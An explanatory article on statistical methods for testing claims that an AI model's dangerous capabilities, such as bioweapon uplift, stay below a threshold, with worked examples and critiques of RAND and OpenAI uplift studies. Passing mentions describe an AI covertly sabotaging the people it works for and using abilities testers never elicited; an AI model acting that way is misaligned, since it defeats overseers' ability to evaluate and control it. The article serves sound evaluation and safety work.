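# Testing claims that an AI model's dangerous capabilities stay below a threshold

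## What does it mean to claim that a model stays below a threshold?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or can help a person do, when testers draw out its abilities as fully as they can. AI developers, government institutes and outside auditors run these evaluations on tasks where success would be dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks or planning the production of a pathogen. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, extra training and effort used to bring out a model's full ability. A capability counts as dangerous when a success rate, ratio or other measure of it reaches or exceeds a set value, called the threshold. Developers publish the results in a model report, which many call a system card or model card.

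Whether a model stays below a threshold matters for both safety and money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulations and company commitments already require risk assessments. These assessments determine whether systems costing billions of dollars go into use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) justifies dangerous capability evaluations by noting that protections against misuse and theft can slow development and restrict beneficial uses, so the company wants to know when a model is capable enough to need them.

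A developer that wants to release a model without stricter safeguards has to defend a threshold safety claim, which says that the model's true level of dangerous capability is below the threshold. A developer can adopt the stricter safeguards without proving that the model is above it. Anthropic did this as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4, without having shown that the model was dangerous. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that Anthropic "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons.

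A model's uplift is the gain in a person's performance from using the model, compared with using the tools already available. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift this way, with search engines, open documents and ordinary software as the baseline. Usage varies. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the UK AI Safety Institute associates the word with bad actors and harmful tasks, whereas OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next.

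Testers measure uplift in controlled trials, ideally randomized ones. Anthropic ran trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only the internet, while another group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Experts graded the plans against a rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the groups were small, with 8 to 10 people each.

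### Four quantities that a claim can limit

The simplest quantity to set a threshold for is a success rate. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi consider a model that succeeds k times in n independent trials, and ask whether its true success rate p is below a safety threshold p₀. If p₀ is 1%, the claim might be that, over the long run, the model breaks into a certain test network in fewer than one in a hundred attempts. Thresholds are rarely this exact at first. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives a possible threshold: the ability to write malicious code and spread through a network, undetected "with high probability" by standard security software. Someone has to turn that description into a number before a test can show whether a model is below the threshold.

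Uplift is usually measured as a ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues divide performance with the model by performance without it. When performance is a success rate, statisticians call this ratio a risk ratio. Their example of the smallest uplift that matters for safety is 5. If 2% of people with a search engine finish the task and 8% with the model do, the ratio is 4 and a claim of "below 5" holds. If nobody could succeed without the model, any success with it makes the ratio infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability.

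An odds ratio looks like a risk ratio but compares odds, which are successes divided by failures. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had the internet alone. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean 34% succeeded with the model, a risk ratio of 3.4. If 50% had succeeded, it would mean 82% with the model, a risk ratio of about 1.6.

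A model's task length is how long a skilled person needs to do the longest tasks that the model completes with a stated reliability, often 50%. A developer might claim that a model's task length for cyberattacks is below eight hours. Such a claim goes out of date quickly. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models complete on their own had been doubling every few months.

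A research speed-up factor is the pace of work with AI divided by the pace without it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* relays Anthropic's statement that its research is significantly faster thanks to Claude but not yet twice as fast, which means a factor below 2.

### The true value and the observed score

Nobody can observe any of these quantities directly. The true success rate is the share of trials that would succeed if testers could repeat the same trial forever. The observed score is the share that succeeded in the trials they ran, and it can differ from the true rate by chance. For example, if a model succeeds 2% of the time and many teams each run 100 trials on it, about 13% of the teams will see no successes.

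A measured rate can also misrepresent a model's capability for reasons other than chance. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, stresses that the rate depends on the model, the elicitation, the scoring rule, the threat model (the account of who might do what harm, and how) and the way testers sample the tasks. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw in software. After Project Naptime added new scaffolding (software that supplies tools and organises the work), the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several.

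More trials with the first set-up would only have made the 5% estimate more precise. So "the true value" means little unless the procedure is specified. Statistical tests account for error due to chance, but judging whether the procedure was good enough requires other evidence.

### Zero successes in 100 trials

Suppose testers run 100 trials of a fixed procedure and see no successes. If the trials are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability of that outcome is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

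| True success rate | Probability of zero successes in 100 trials |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 3% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

Each row of the table is a simple hypothesis, which fixes a single probability distribution for the data. "The rate is below 1%" is a composite hypothesis, which allows many distributions, because the rate could be zero, 0.1%, 0.5% or any other value below 1%. The probability of a clean result ranges from about 37% to 100% depending on the true rate, so the question "how probable are these data if the safety claim is true?" has no single answer. Averaging over the possible rates would give one, but someone must first decide how much weight each rate gets. Equal weight on all rates from zero to 1% gives 63%, while putting most of the weight near 1% gives about 37%. The reasons for choosing one weighting over another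 have to come from outside the 100 trials.

The standard test avoids this problem by starting from the hypothesis that the safety claim is false. A null hypothesis is one that testers retain unless the data give them grounds to reject it. For a safety claim with a threshold of 1%, the suitable null hypothesis is that the true rate is 1% or more. This hypothesis is also composite, but it has a worst case, a rate of exactly 1%, which gives a clean result its highest probability, 37%. That figure is the p-value, the highest probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as favourable to the safety claim as the one observed.

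Researchers conventionally reject a null hypothesis only when the p-value is 5% or less. By that standard, 100 clean trials support "below 3%", where the p-value is 4.8%, but not "below 1%", where it is 37%. Statisticians call this kind of one-sided test, whose null hypothesis is that the value is at or beyond the limit, a non-inferiority test. The 37% is the probability of getting 100 clean trials if the model's rate were exactly 1%. It is not the probability that the rate is 1% or more, which also depends on how plausible such rates were before the test.

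Testers who conclude that a model's success rate is below 3% if it fails all 100 trials can make two kinds of error. If the true rate is 3% or more and the model happens to fail every time, they draw a false safety conclusion. This is a type I error, and under this rule its probability is at most 4.8%. If the true rate is below 3% but the model succeeds at least once, they miss a correct conclusion, which is a type II error.

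Power is the probability that a test supports a claim when the claim is true. The safety claim covers many possible rates, and the test's power depends on which one is the model's true rate. This rule has 90% power if the true rate is 0.1%, but only 37% if it is 1%, even though 1% is also well under the threshold. Running more trials and allowing a few successes would give higher power.

Whether an error is called a false positive or a false negative depends on the null hypothesis. Vaccaro and colleagues have in mind trials that test for uplift, so they call an overlooked danger a false negative, which they consider worse than a false alarm. In a test whose null hypothesis is that the danger exists, the same mistake is a false positive. The term "false safety conclusion" describes this mistake in both kinds of test.

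An upper confidence bound is often more informative than a p-value. Testers compute it so that, in repeated studies, it lies above the true value with a stated frequency, such as 95%. If a model succeeds in none of 100 trials, the 95% bound on its success rate is 2.95%, because a model with that true rate would have a 5% chance of no successes. If the bound is below the threshold, the safety claim passes the test at the 5% level. The 95% describes how often the method gives a bound above the true value over many studies. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this model's rate is below 2.95%.

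A composite hypothesis is different from a claim with several parts, though the two are easily confused. "Below 1%" is a composite hypothesis because it covers many values of one quantity. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 makes claims about separate capabilities. It denies that the model crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research, and that it has the capabilities relating to the synthesis of novel chemical or biological weapons. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the combined claim is false if either part is false. How the error rates combine depends on whether the developer asserts the parts only together or asserts each one separately.

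### Why "can" is easier to show than "cannot"

One verified success may be enough to show that a model can do something. Barnett and Thiergart say that a completed task sets a lower bound on the model's capability. Verifying the success takes work, because the scoring may be faulty or the model may have cheated. Kaur compares the odds of two hypotheses, that some elicitation would produce the harmful output and that none would. If the procedure reports a false success with probability ε, then a reproduced success multiplies the odds of "capable" by 1/ε, which is 100 when ε is 1%. When the output is rare, a failure barely changes the odds, because a capable model would nearly always fail too. The factor 1/ε is somewhat too high, because it assumes that a capable model would almost surely yield the finding. For a rare output the factor is smaller, but it is still large if true successes are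 much more common than false ones.

But a single success refutes only the claim "never", not the claim "below 1%". After one success in 100 trials, the 95% lower confidence bound, calculated in the same way as the upper one, is just 0.05%. In Kaur's comparison of a 1% rate with a 0.5% rate over 520 prompts, one harmful output favours the lower rate by a factor of about 7, because a 1% rate would produce about five on average. No harmful output favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Anyone who claims that a rate is above a threshold needs enough trials to show it, as does a developer who claims that it is below.

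The harder problem for negative claims is that elicitation methods nobody tried might have revealed more capability. Bengio and colleagues write that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and that current tests are not enough to rule out a given harmful capability. Barnett and Thiergart go further, arguing that evaluations cannot set any upper bound on capability with current methods, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation was as good as it could be.

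This is compatible with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, who derive exact tests for concluding that a capability rate is below a threshold. Their tests put an upper bound on the success rate under the procedure that testers used. Barnett and Thiergart have in mind the best procedure that anyone might find, and trials with a weaker procedure can't bound its success rate, however many are run. For example, a million runs of GPT-4 Turbo with its original set-up would not have revealed the 71%.

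How much this matters depends on the danger. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators only need to elicit more from the model than attackers can, and evaluators can have advantages, such as versions of the model without safety training or the means to train it for the dangerous task. But an AI system that acts on its own against its developer's wishes might use abilities that no human tester managed to elicit.

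*Safety Cases* (2024), which examines how developers could argue that a system is safe, notes that advances in scaffolding after release could make a system dangerous. An argument that a system is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities is therefore conservative only if the developer demonstrates a large margin of safety. That margin shrinks as models improve. The broadcaster WDBO quotes Anthropic as saying that its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully assisting a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that for today's models "the evidence is no longer certain".

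## Why does "no significant difference" not show that uplift is below the threshold?

Suppose a developer gives 100 people a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one. All of them can use the internet, and half can also use a model. Six of the 50 people with the model succeed, compared with five of the 50 without it. In the usual analysis, the null hypothesis is that the model gives no uplift, which means a true risk ratio of 1 or less. Statisticians call this a superiority test because it tests whether one group does better than the other. Here the p-value is about 37%, so the developer finds no significant difference, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that the model is safe.

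A trial would often find no significant difference even if the model doubled people's success rate from 10% to 20%. With 50 people in each group, about 60% of trials would find no significant uplift. With 200 in each group, about 14% would. A developer who treats a non-significant result as proof of safety is therefore more likely to get that result by running a smaller trial. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) explains that a large p-value is only an absence of evidence against the null hypothesis.

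Researchers in other sciences have made the same mistake. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of "null results"*, re-examined 15 findings of "no effect" that a large cancer biology project had tried to replicate. The project counted a replication as a success if neither the original study nor the repeat found a significant effect, and 11 of the 15 passed. Pawel and colleagues then asked whether both studies showed that the effect was small. Even with a generous definition of small, only 4 of the 15 passed, and the other 11 were inconclusive. To reach 11 successes, they would have had to count effects of more than two standard deviations as small.

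### Starting from the danger

The remedy is to reverse the null hypothesis, as in the test of a success rate. For a claim that the risk ratio is below 2, it becomes "the true ratio is 2 or more". (The figure of 2 is only an illustration here. Choosing a threshold is a separate problem.)

The worst case is again a value exactly at the threshold, so one test at 2 covers every higher ratio. The reason is easiest to see with logarithms. If a of n people succeed with the model and c of m succeed without it, the logarithm of the observed ratio varies from trial to trial in roughly a bell curve around the logarithm of the true ratio. The usual approximation for its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

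s = √(1/a − 1/n + 1/c − 1/m).

A quantity with a bell-curve distribution has a 5% chance of falling more than 1.645 standard errors below its centre. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693. So the testers conclude "below 2" only if the natural logarithm of the observed ratio is at least 1.645 standard errors below 0.693.

If the true ratio is exactly 2, the curve is centred on 0.693, and the rule leads to a false safety conclusion 5% of the time. If the true ratio is 3, the curve is centred on 1.099, which is 0.405 higher. To pass, the result must then fall below the centre by 0.405 plus the 1.645 standard errors. With a standard error of 0.286, that is a total of 3.06 standard errors, which happens about once in a thousand trials. Any true ratio above 2 adds a similar gap, so the error rate never exceeds 5%.

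| True risk ratio | Probability of concluding "below 2" (standard error 0.286) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78% |
| 1.5 | 26% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 2.5 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% |

The conclusion is correct in the top two rows, so the percentages there are the test's power. In the other rows, it is a false safety conclusion. A superiority test controls a different error, which is reporting uplift when there is none. It does not limit the chance of missing a doubling, so that chance could be 60% in the trial with 50 people per group.

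### The same rule as an upper bound

Let x be the logarithm of the observed ratio. The rule requires x ≤ 0.693 − 1.645s, or equivalently x + 1.645s ≤ 0.693. The left side of the second inequality is the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the logarithm of the true ratio, and raising e to that power gives the bound on the ratio itself. So testing at the threshold is the same as checking that the upper bound lies below it. The bound is more useful to readers, because someone who prefers a threshold of 1.5 or 3 can compare the bound with that threshold without a new calculation.

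Three invented trials show how far this rule can depart from a superiority test.

| | Small trial | Medium trial | Large trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes with the model | 6 of 50 | 24 of 200 | 260 of 2,000 |
| Successes without it | 5 of 50 | 20 of 200 | 200 of 2,000 |
| Observed risk ratio | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Standard error of its logarithm | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| p-value for "no uplift" | 37% | 26% | 0.15% |
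| p-value for "ratio of 2 or more" | 19% | 3.7% | below 0.001% |
| One-sided 95% upper bound | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Is "below 2" supported? | No | Yes | Yes |

In the small trial, the ratio of success rates is 1.2, and its logarithm is 0.182. The standard error is √(1/6 − 1/50 + 1/5 − 1/50) = 0.572, and 1.645 times that is 0.940. The sum of 0.182 and 0.940 is 1.123 before rounding the terms, and e to the power 1.123 is about 3.1. The data are therefore compatible with a model that triples the success rate, so the safety claim fails.

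The medium trial has the same observed ratio of 1.2 and is also not significant, but its upper bound of 1.9 is just low enough for the claim to pass. In the large trial the uplift is highly significant, so the model almost certainly helps, but the upper bound of 1.5 is below the threshold. A developer who looked only at significance would be reassured by the small trial and alarmed by the large one, even though the large one supports the claim much better.

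Statistically significant uplift doesn't show whether the uplift is above or below the threshold. If 40 of 200 people had succeeded with the model and 20 of 200 without it, the uplift would again be significant, but the bound would be about 3.0, so the claim would fail.

A test can fail to confirm a claim without refuting it. *Confirming the Null* (Dale, 2023) describes three possible outcomes based on the confidence interval, which is the range of values that are plausible given the data. The data confirm a hypothesis if the whole interval lies inside it, reject it if the whole interval lies outside, and are inconclusive if the interval lies partly inside and partly outside. In the small trial, the lower and upper 95% bounds are 0.47 and 3.1. This range includes values on both sides of the threshold of 2, so the trial doesn't show whether the uplift is above or below it.

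Dale's account also explains why researchers can confirm "below 2" but can never confirm that a model makes exactly no difference. An interval always has some width, so even if the true ratio is 1 and the trial is large enough to exclude 1.01, the interval will still contain values other than 1. Researchers who want to show that a model adds nothing therefore have to say how small an effect they will count as nothing.

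### One side or two

Medical researchers faced this problem when they wanted to show that a cheaper drug worked as well as an established one. They addressed it with the equivalence test, in which researchers choose a limit on each side of "no difference" and try to show that the true effect lies between them. For a risk ratio, the limits might be 0.5 and 2.

The standard method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. One tests the null hypothesis that the ratio is 2 or more, and the other tests the null hypothesis that it is 0.5 or less. Researchers declare equivalence only if they reject both at the 5% level. The overall p-value is the larger of the two tests' p-values. In the medium trial these are 3.7% for the upper limit and about 0.1% for the lower, so the overall p-value is 3.7% and the model passes. Pawel and colleagues note that this is the same as checking whether the two-sided 90% confidence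 interval lies between the limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because it leaves out 5% at each end.

The choice of confidence bound can change whether a claim passes. Krishnamachari's method for equivalence claims uses the two-sided 95% interval, whose upper end is a one-sided 97.5% bound. For the medium trial, this upper end is 2.1, so the claim that passed above would fail. Either convention is defensible, as long as the developer chooses both the convention and the threshold before seeing the results.

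Vaccaro and colleagues recommend two one-sided tests (TOST) whenever an uplift study finds no significant difference. But a claim that uplift is below a ceiling needs only the upper test, called the non-inferiority test. A model that makes people worse at a dangerous task stays below the ceiling, yet it would fail an equivalence test if the drop were large enough. Dropping the lower test leaves the risk of a false safety conclusion at 5%, because the upper test alone controls that risk.

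If people do much worse with a model than without it, the result also deserves a second look, because the model may have refused to answer or the participants may not have known how to use it. In that case the trial has only put a limit on the uplift from a model that refuses or is used badly, and the same model could give more help to someone better prepared.

### How two studies in 2024 reported their results

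Two studies from early 2024 used a superiority test to answer a question about safety. They concern models from 2023, which developers have long since surpassed, so the studies are now interesting mainly for their reasoning.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at the research organisation RAND. Twelve three-person teams each planned a biological attack within one of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a language model, LLM A, and one had the internet and a different model, LLM B. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work at most 80 hours. Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and for operational feasibility, and the researchers combined the two scores into one for viability.

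Plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans made without one (3.30 versus 3.52, p = 0.64). Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet teams, and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower, but neither difference was significant. No plan scored in the range that the experts called satisfactory.

In their key findings, Mouton and colleagues wrote that planning such an attack "currently lies beyond" what the models could assist with, and cited the lack of a significant difference. They were more careful in their conclusions, where they wrote that they could have detected a change of about 1 point but would have needed ten times the sample to detect one of 0.22, and that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". RAND's summary said that the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Walsh (2024), writing in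 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted a stronger version, that language models "do not increase the risk". He thought this might overstate the results, since the exercise tested only planning, and added that the same difference in scores could have been significant with many more participants.

An upper bound on the gain would have been more informative. The published scores give a one-sided 95% bound of about +0.6 points for the two models together. The researchers could therefore have claimed that the average gain was below a danger threshold of 1 point, if they had set it beforehand, but not below a threshold of half a point. For LLM A alone, with four teams, the bound is about +1.6 points, so the combined bound hides how little the exercise could establish about either model. These figures assume that scores roughly follow a bell curve, which is hard to check with so few teams.

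None of the eight teams with models produced a satisfactory plan, but if they count as repeats of one procedure, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users fell back on ordinary searches. The researchers did not test models without guardrails, so any limit their scores support applies to models with safeguards.

The other study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Everyone completed five research tasks covering the stages of making a biological threat, and specialists graded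 the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, access to GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 points for the other group.

OpenAI found none of these differences statistically significant and called the result "at most a mild uplift". It again used a null hypothesis of no uplift, and it applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error allowance among all the tests in a study. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure and so made no correction.

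The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many outcomes with no prior hypothesis, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. He also noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen only once in 32 times if each result were a fair coin toss. The same people did all five tasks, so their scores are not independent, which weakens this second argument. His objection to the correction is sound. When the null hypothesis is "no uplift", a stricter correction seems cautious but favours the developer, because it makes a danger harder to find. If the null hypothesis were reversed, the same correction would make it harder to claim safety. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest reporting both corrected and uncorrected p-values in uplift studies, because strict corrections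 can hide real risks.

Marcus pointed to one task, formulation, which covers preparing a pathogen for use. Four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, the level OpenAI had used as a mark of concern, against one of the 25 without it. He suggested, as one possible reading, that experts were four times as likely to succeed with the model. But the one-sided 95% lower and upper bounds on that ratio are about 0.7 and 24, and even those are rough because only one expert without GPT-4 reached that score. He also picked out this task after seeing the results. The data can't show whether GPT-4 helped with formulation.

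We can infer a little more from the average scores. If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, then significance on a one-sided test means that the lower 95% bound was above zero. The upper bound is as far above 0.88 as the lower one is below it, so it must have been under 1.76 points. In that case, OpenAI could have replaced "at most mild" with "at most 1.76 points out of ten", and readers could have judged for themselves whether that was mild. OpenAI explained that it didn't offer such a limit because nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous. It also acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects, and that standard methods guard against false alarms when an overlooked danger may do far more harm.

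Marcus added that "you can't prove a null hypothesis". That is true of the hypothesis of exactly no difference, for the reason Dale gives. But a larger study could have shown that the gain was below a stated number of points, though only for written answers. Neither study had participants do laboratory work, unlike a randomised trial in 2025.

### The case for keeping "no uplift" as the null hypothesis

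Some people will find the reversed null hypothesis unfair because it treats a product as dangerous until its maker shows otherwise. Dale quotes a textbook that compares testing to a criminal trial, where the court presumes innocence unless the evidence of guilt is strong. On that view, whoever wants to restrict a model should have to show that it gives uplift.

Superiority tests also have practical advantages. They need no threshold, which helps while nobody agrees on one, and a significant result can serve as an early warning. Reversing the null hypothesis tends to require larger trials, which carry a safety risk. OpenAI kept its study to 100 people partly because every such study creates a new group of people who have learned more about making biological threats.

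Dale has two replies to the courtroom comparison. First, a researcher can remain undecided, whereas a court must convict or acquit. Second, calling a hypothesis "null" is no reason to believe it, especially when it was implausible from the start. The second reply applies fairly strongly to uplift, because a model that is useful for ordinary research will probably help at least slightly with some steps of a dangerous project. A large enough trial will therefore usually find statistically significant uplift, even if the amount is too small to matter.

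The presumption of innocence may still be a reasonable rule for deciding who has to act when the evidence is inconclusive. A government could let developers release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous. But such a model would accurately be described as "not shown to be above the threshold", which is a much weaker claim than "below the threshold". OpenAI moved away from waiting for proof. In June 2025, according to Fortune (2025), its head of safety systems expected some successors of o3 to reach the company's high-risk level for biology. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* rejected waiting to see whether a biological attack happens before deciding how much protection is enough.

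The need to limit how many people learn dangerous things is harder to address, and it may mean that some trials should stay small. Developers would then have to report many of those trials as inconclusive and rely on other evidence or on safeguards.

A superiority test can support a safety claim if the trial is large enough. Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that matters for safety. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the logarithm of that threshold must then be at least 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29 standard errors above zero. A non-significant estimate is less than 1.645 standard errors above zero, so its one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is less than 3.29 standard errors above zero, and therefore below the threshold.

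The implication does not hold if the power is lower. At 80%, a common choice in other research, a trial designed around a threshold of 2 could give a non-significant result with an upper bound as high as 2.5. The implication can also fail in a trial that was planned to be large enough, because planned power depends on a guess about how many people will succeed without the model. If fewer do, the standard error grows and the upper bound may exceed the threshold. Testers will notice this if they calculate the bound from the actual results, but may miss it if they rely on the planned power.

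## How should the threshold and the tolerated error rates be chosen?

The threshold of 2 in the examples so far was arbitrary. A threshold that protects people has to be based on an estimate of harm and a decision about how much harm is tolerable.

Suppose that 50 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and that each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding with the tools it already has. That makes 0.05 successes a year, or one every 20 years. If a government will tolerate one additional success every 20 years because of an AI model, the model may at most double the success rate, so the threshold is a risk ratio of 2. In general, the threshold is

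1 + h/(a × b),

where h is the tolerated number of additional successes per year, a is the number of attempts per year and b is the success rate without the model.

The threshold depends heavily on guesses. With 200 attempts a year instead of 50, it falls to 1.25. If the model also leads twice as many groups to try, the extra attempts use up the whole allowance, even if the model gives no uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues use a ratio of 5 as an example, without deriving it. In the first scenario, that ratio would mean four additional successes every 20 years.

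For a model that might cause harm by itself, testers can start from the number of opportunities it will have to do so. *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (Duvenaud, 2024) describes how a team at Anthropic did this for sabotage, in which a model covertly undermines the people it works for. The team gathered statistics on single interactions, simulated the hundreds of thousands of interactions in a year of deployment, and worked back to a threshold. For instance, if a model has 100,000 independent opportunities a year and the tolerable chance of any successful sabotage is 1%, its success rate per opportunity must stay below about one in ten million.

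Duvenaud conceded that the new tests still didn't settle exactly where the thresholds should be. The team had tried to combine separate thresholds for hacking, planning and social engineering, but couldn't defend the result.

### How drug regulators justify a margin

Drug regulators have decades of experience with this problem. When an effective treatment for a deadly disease exists, giving patients a placebo is unethical, so researchers try to show that a new drug is not much worse than the existing one. The largest loss of effectiveness they will accept is called the non-inferiority margin, and it plays the same role as the threshold in an uplift test.

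The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes its method in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). It first estimates the existing drug's whole benefit from past trials, then asks doctors how much of that benefit patients could acceptably lose. For reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, the existing drug was streptokinase. Earlier trials had found that streptokinase cut deaths by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower 95% bound of 2.1 points. The FDA used the more cautious 2.1 and judged that a new drug must not lose more than half of it. The reteplase trial therefore had to rule out an increase in deaths of 1.05 points compared with streptokinase. It did, and reteplase went on sale.

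The 2.1 came from data, but the decision to preserve half was a value judgement. Setting a threshold for uplift also requires both data and a value judgement. Researchers can estimate the number of attempts and the success rate without the model, but they cannot determine by experiment how many additional attacks are tolerable.

For tenecteplase, a later drug of the same kind, the FDA set the limit as a ratio of death rates instead of a difference. Deaths among untreated patients had been falling, so a fixed number of percentage points would have represented a growing share of the benefit. The existing treatment cut the risk of death to at most 0.78 of the risk on placebo. To keep half of that reduction, the new drug's risk could be at most 0.89 of the risk on placebo, or 0.89/0.78 = 1.14 times the existing drug's. The trial's upper bound on this ratio was 1.104, which is below the limit.

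Whoever sets an uplift threshold has to recalculate it when the baseline changes, even if the threshold is a ratio. If better search tools raise the success rate without the model from 0.1% to 0.2%, a ratio of 2 allows twice as many additional successful attacks as before.

The FDA guidance covers only whether drugs work. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) also covers safety, where it bases the margin on an acceptable increase in risk. Safety comparisons are closer to uplift claims because they involve no benefit to preserve.

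The two agencies differ over how much practicality should influence the margin. The FDA accepts that large heart trials seldom have to show that a drug preserves more than half the benefit, because the trials would otherwise be impossibly big. The EMA calls it bad practice to choose an arbitrary margin just because a trial can achieve it, and wants researchers to admit that they cannot meet the expected standard. The EMA's position suits uplift trials better. The trial with 50 people per group in the last section could rule out ratios above 3.1, but that limit comes from the trial's size and doesn't show whether tripling the success rate would be dangerous.

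### Thresholds chosen after the results

A developer that chooses the threshold after seeing the results can always pass. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2020) considers a researcher who computes the confidence interval, then places the margin just outside it, and so claims success every time, whatever the truth.

Even limited freedom to raise the threshold after the test makes false safety conclusions more likely. Suppose the true risk ratio is 2.5, the danger threshold is 2 and the standard error is 0.286, as in the last section's table. Testing against 2 leads to a false safety conclusion 0.8% of the time. A developer willing to argue afterwards that the right threshold was 3 will declare the model safe about 16% of the time, and one willing to go as high as 4 will do so 50% of the time.

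The small trial's upper bound is still valid, so it is fair to report that the trial found the ratio to be below 3.1. But it is wrong to present 3.1 as the point where danger begins. A claim fitted this closely to the data also often fails to replicate. If the threshold equals the first trial's upper bound, a second trial of the same size passes only when its estimate is no higher than the first one's, which happens half the time.

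Campbell and Gustafson argue that the margin should be independent of the data, but that it doesn't matter when it is written down. In a trial of the inhaled insulin Afrezza, the company specified no margin, but US regulators still accepted that the drug was non-inferior. The upper bound on the difference in a measure of blood sugar was 0.3 percentage points, below the standard margin of 0.4 for insulins. For the blood thinner ximelagatran, the company specified a margin of 2 percentage points in advance and met it. Regulators refused approval, partly because they judged the margin too large and partly because of possible liver damage.

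The EMA strongly discourages setting margins late because it is hard to prove that the results did not influence them. AI evaluation has no equivalent of the standard insulin margin, so a developer that sets a threshold late has little evidence that it chose the threshold independently of the results.

### Drift from one model to the next

A developer may prefer to compare a new model with its predecessor, which is already in use. Suppose each model must give less than 1.5 times the success rate of the one before. The first model gives 1.2 times the success rate of people without AI, and each later model gives 1.2 times the rate of its predecessor.

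| Model | Ratio to its predecessor | Ratio to people without AI | Below 1.5 times its predecessor? | Below 2 times the fixed baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | – | 1.20 | – | Yes |
| Second | 1.2 | 1.44 | Yes | Yes |
| Third | 1.2 | 1.73 | Yes | Yes |
| Fourth | 1.2 | 2.07 | Yes | No |
| Fifth | 1.2 | 2.49 | Yes | No |
| Sixth | 1.2 | 2.99 | Yes | No |

If each model's success rate is 20% higher than its predecessor's, every later model passes the comparison, even when the trials are large enough to measure the ratios perfectly. By the fourth model after the first, the success rate has more than doubled, and by the tenth it would be 6.2 times the original. Repeated 20% increases will eventually exceed any limit, as long as the success rate has room to rise.

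Results that Vaccaro and colleagues collected from Anthropic's reports show the same pattern. On a task about reconstructing a virus, the uplift ratio was 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, all models from 2025. The ratio rose by 38% and then by 8%, so both steps would have passed a rule that allowed 40% per step, although the total increase was 49%. These are estimates without error margins, so chance may account for part of the differences.

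The remedy is to measure every model against the same baseline, people working without AI, and to keep the same threshold. Each trial needs its own control group, with the same tools as earlier groups, because participants, tasks and grading change between trials. On another task, planning how to acquire a bioweapon, one report gave a ratio of 2.1 in its trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while a later report gave 1.5 for the same model.

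The definition of uplift can itself let the baseline move. If "the tools already available" includes last year's models, each new model adds only a little to them. A developer can reasonably argue that releasing a model adds little risk when an equally capable one is already public, and current tools are the relevant comparison for that decision. But the total risk still grows, and this growth is visible only against a fixed baseline, so developers should report the uplift ratios for both baselines.

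### Buffers below the danger threshold

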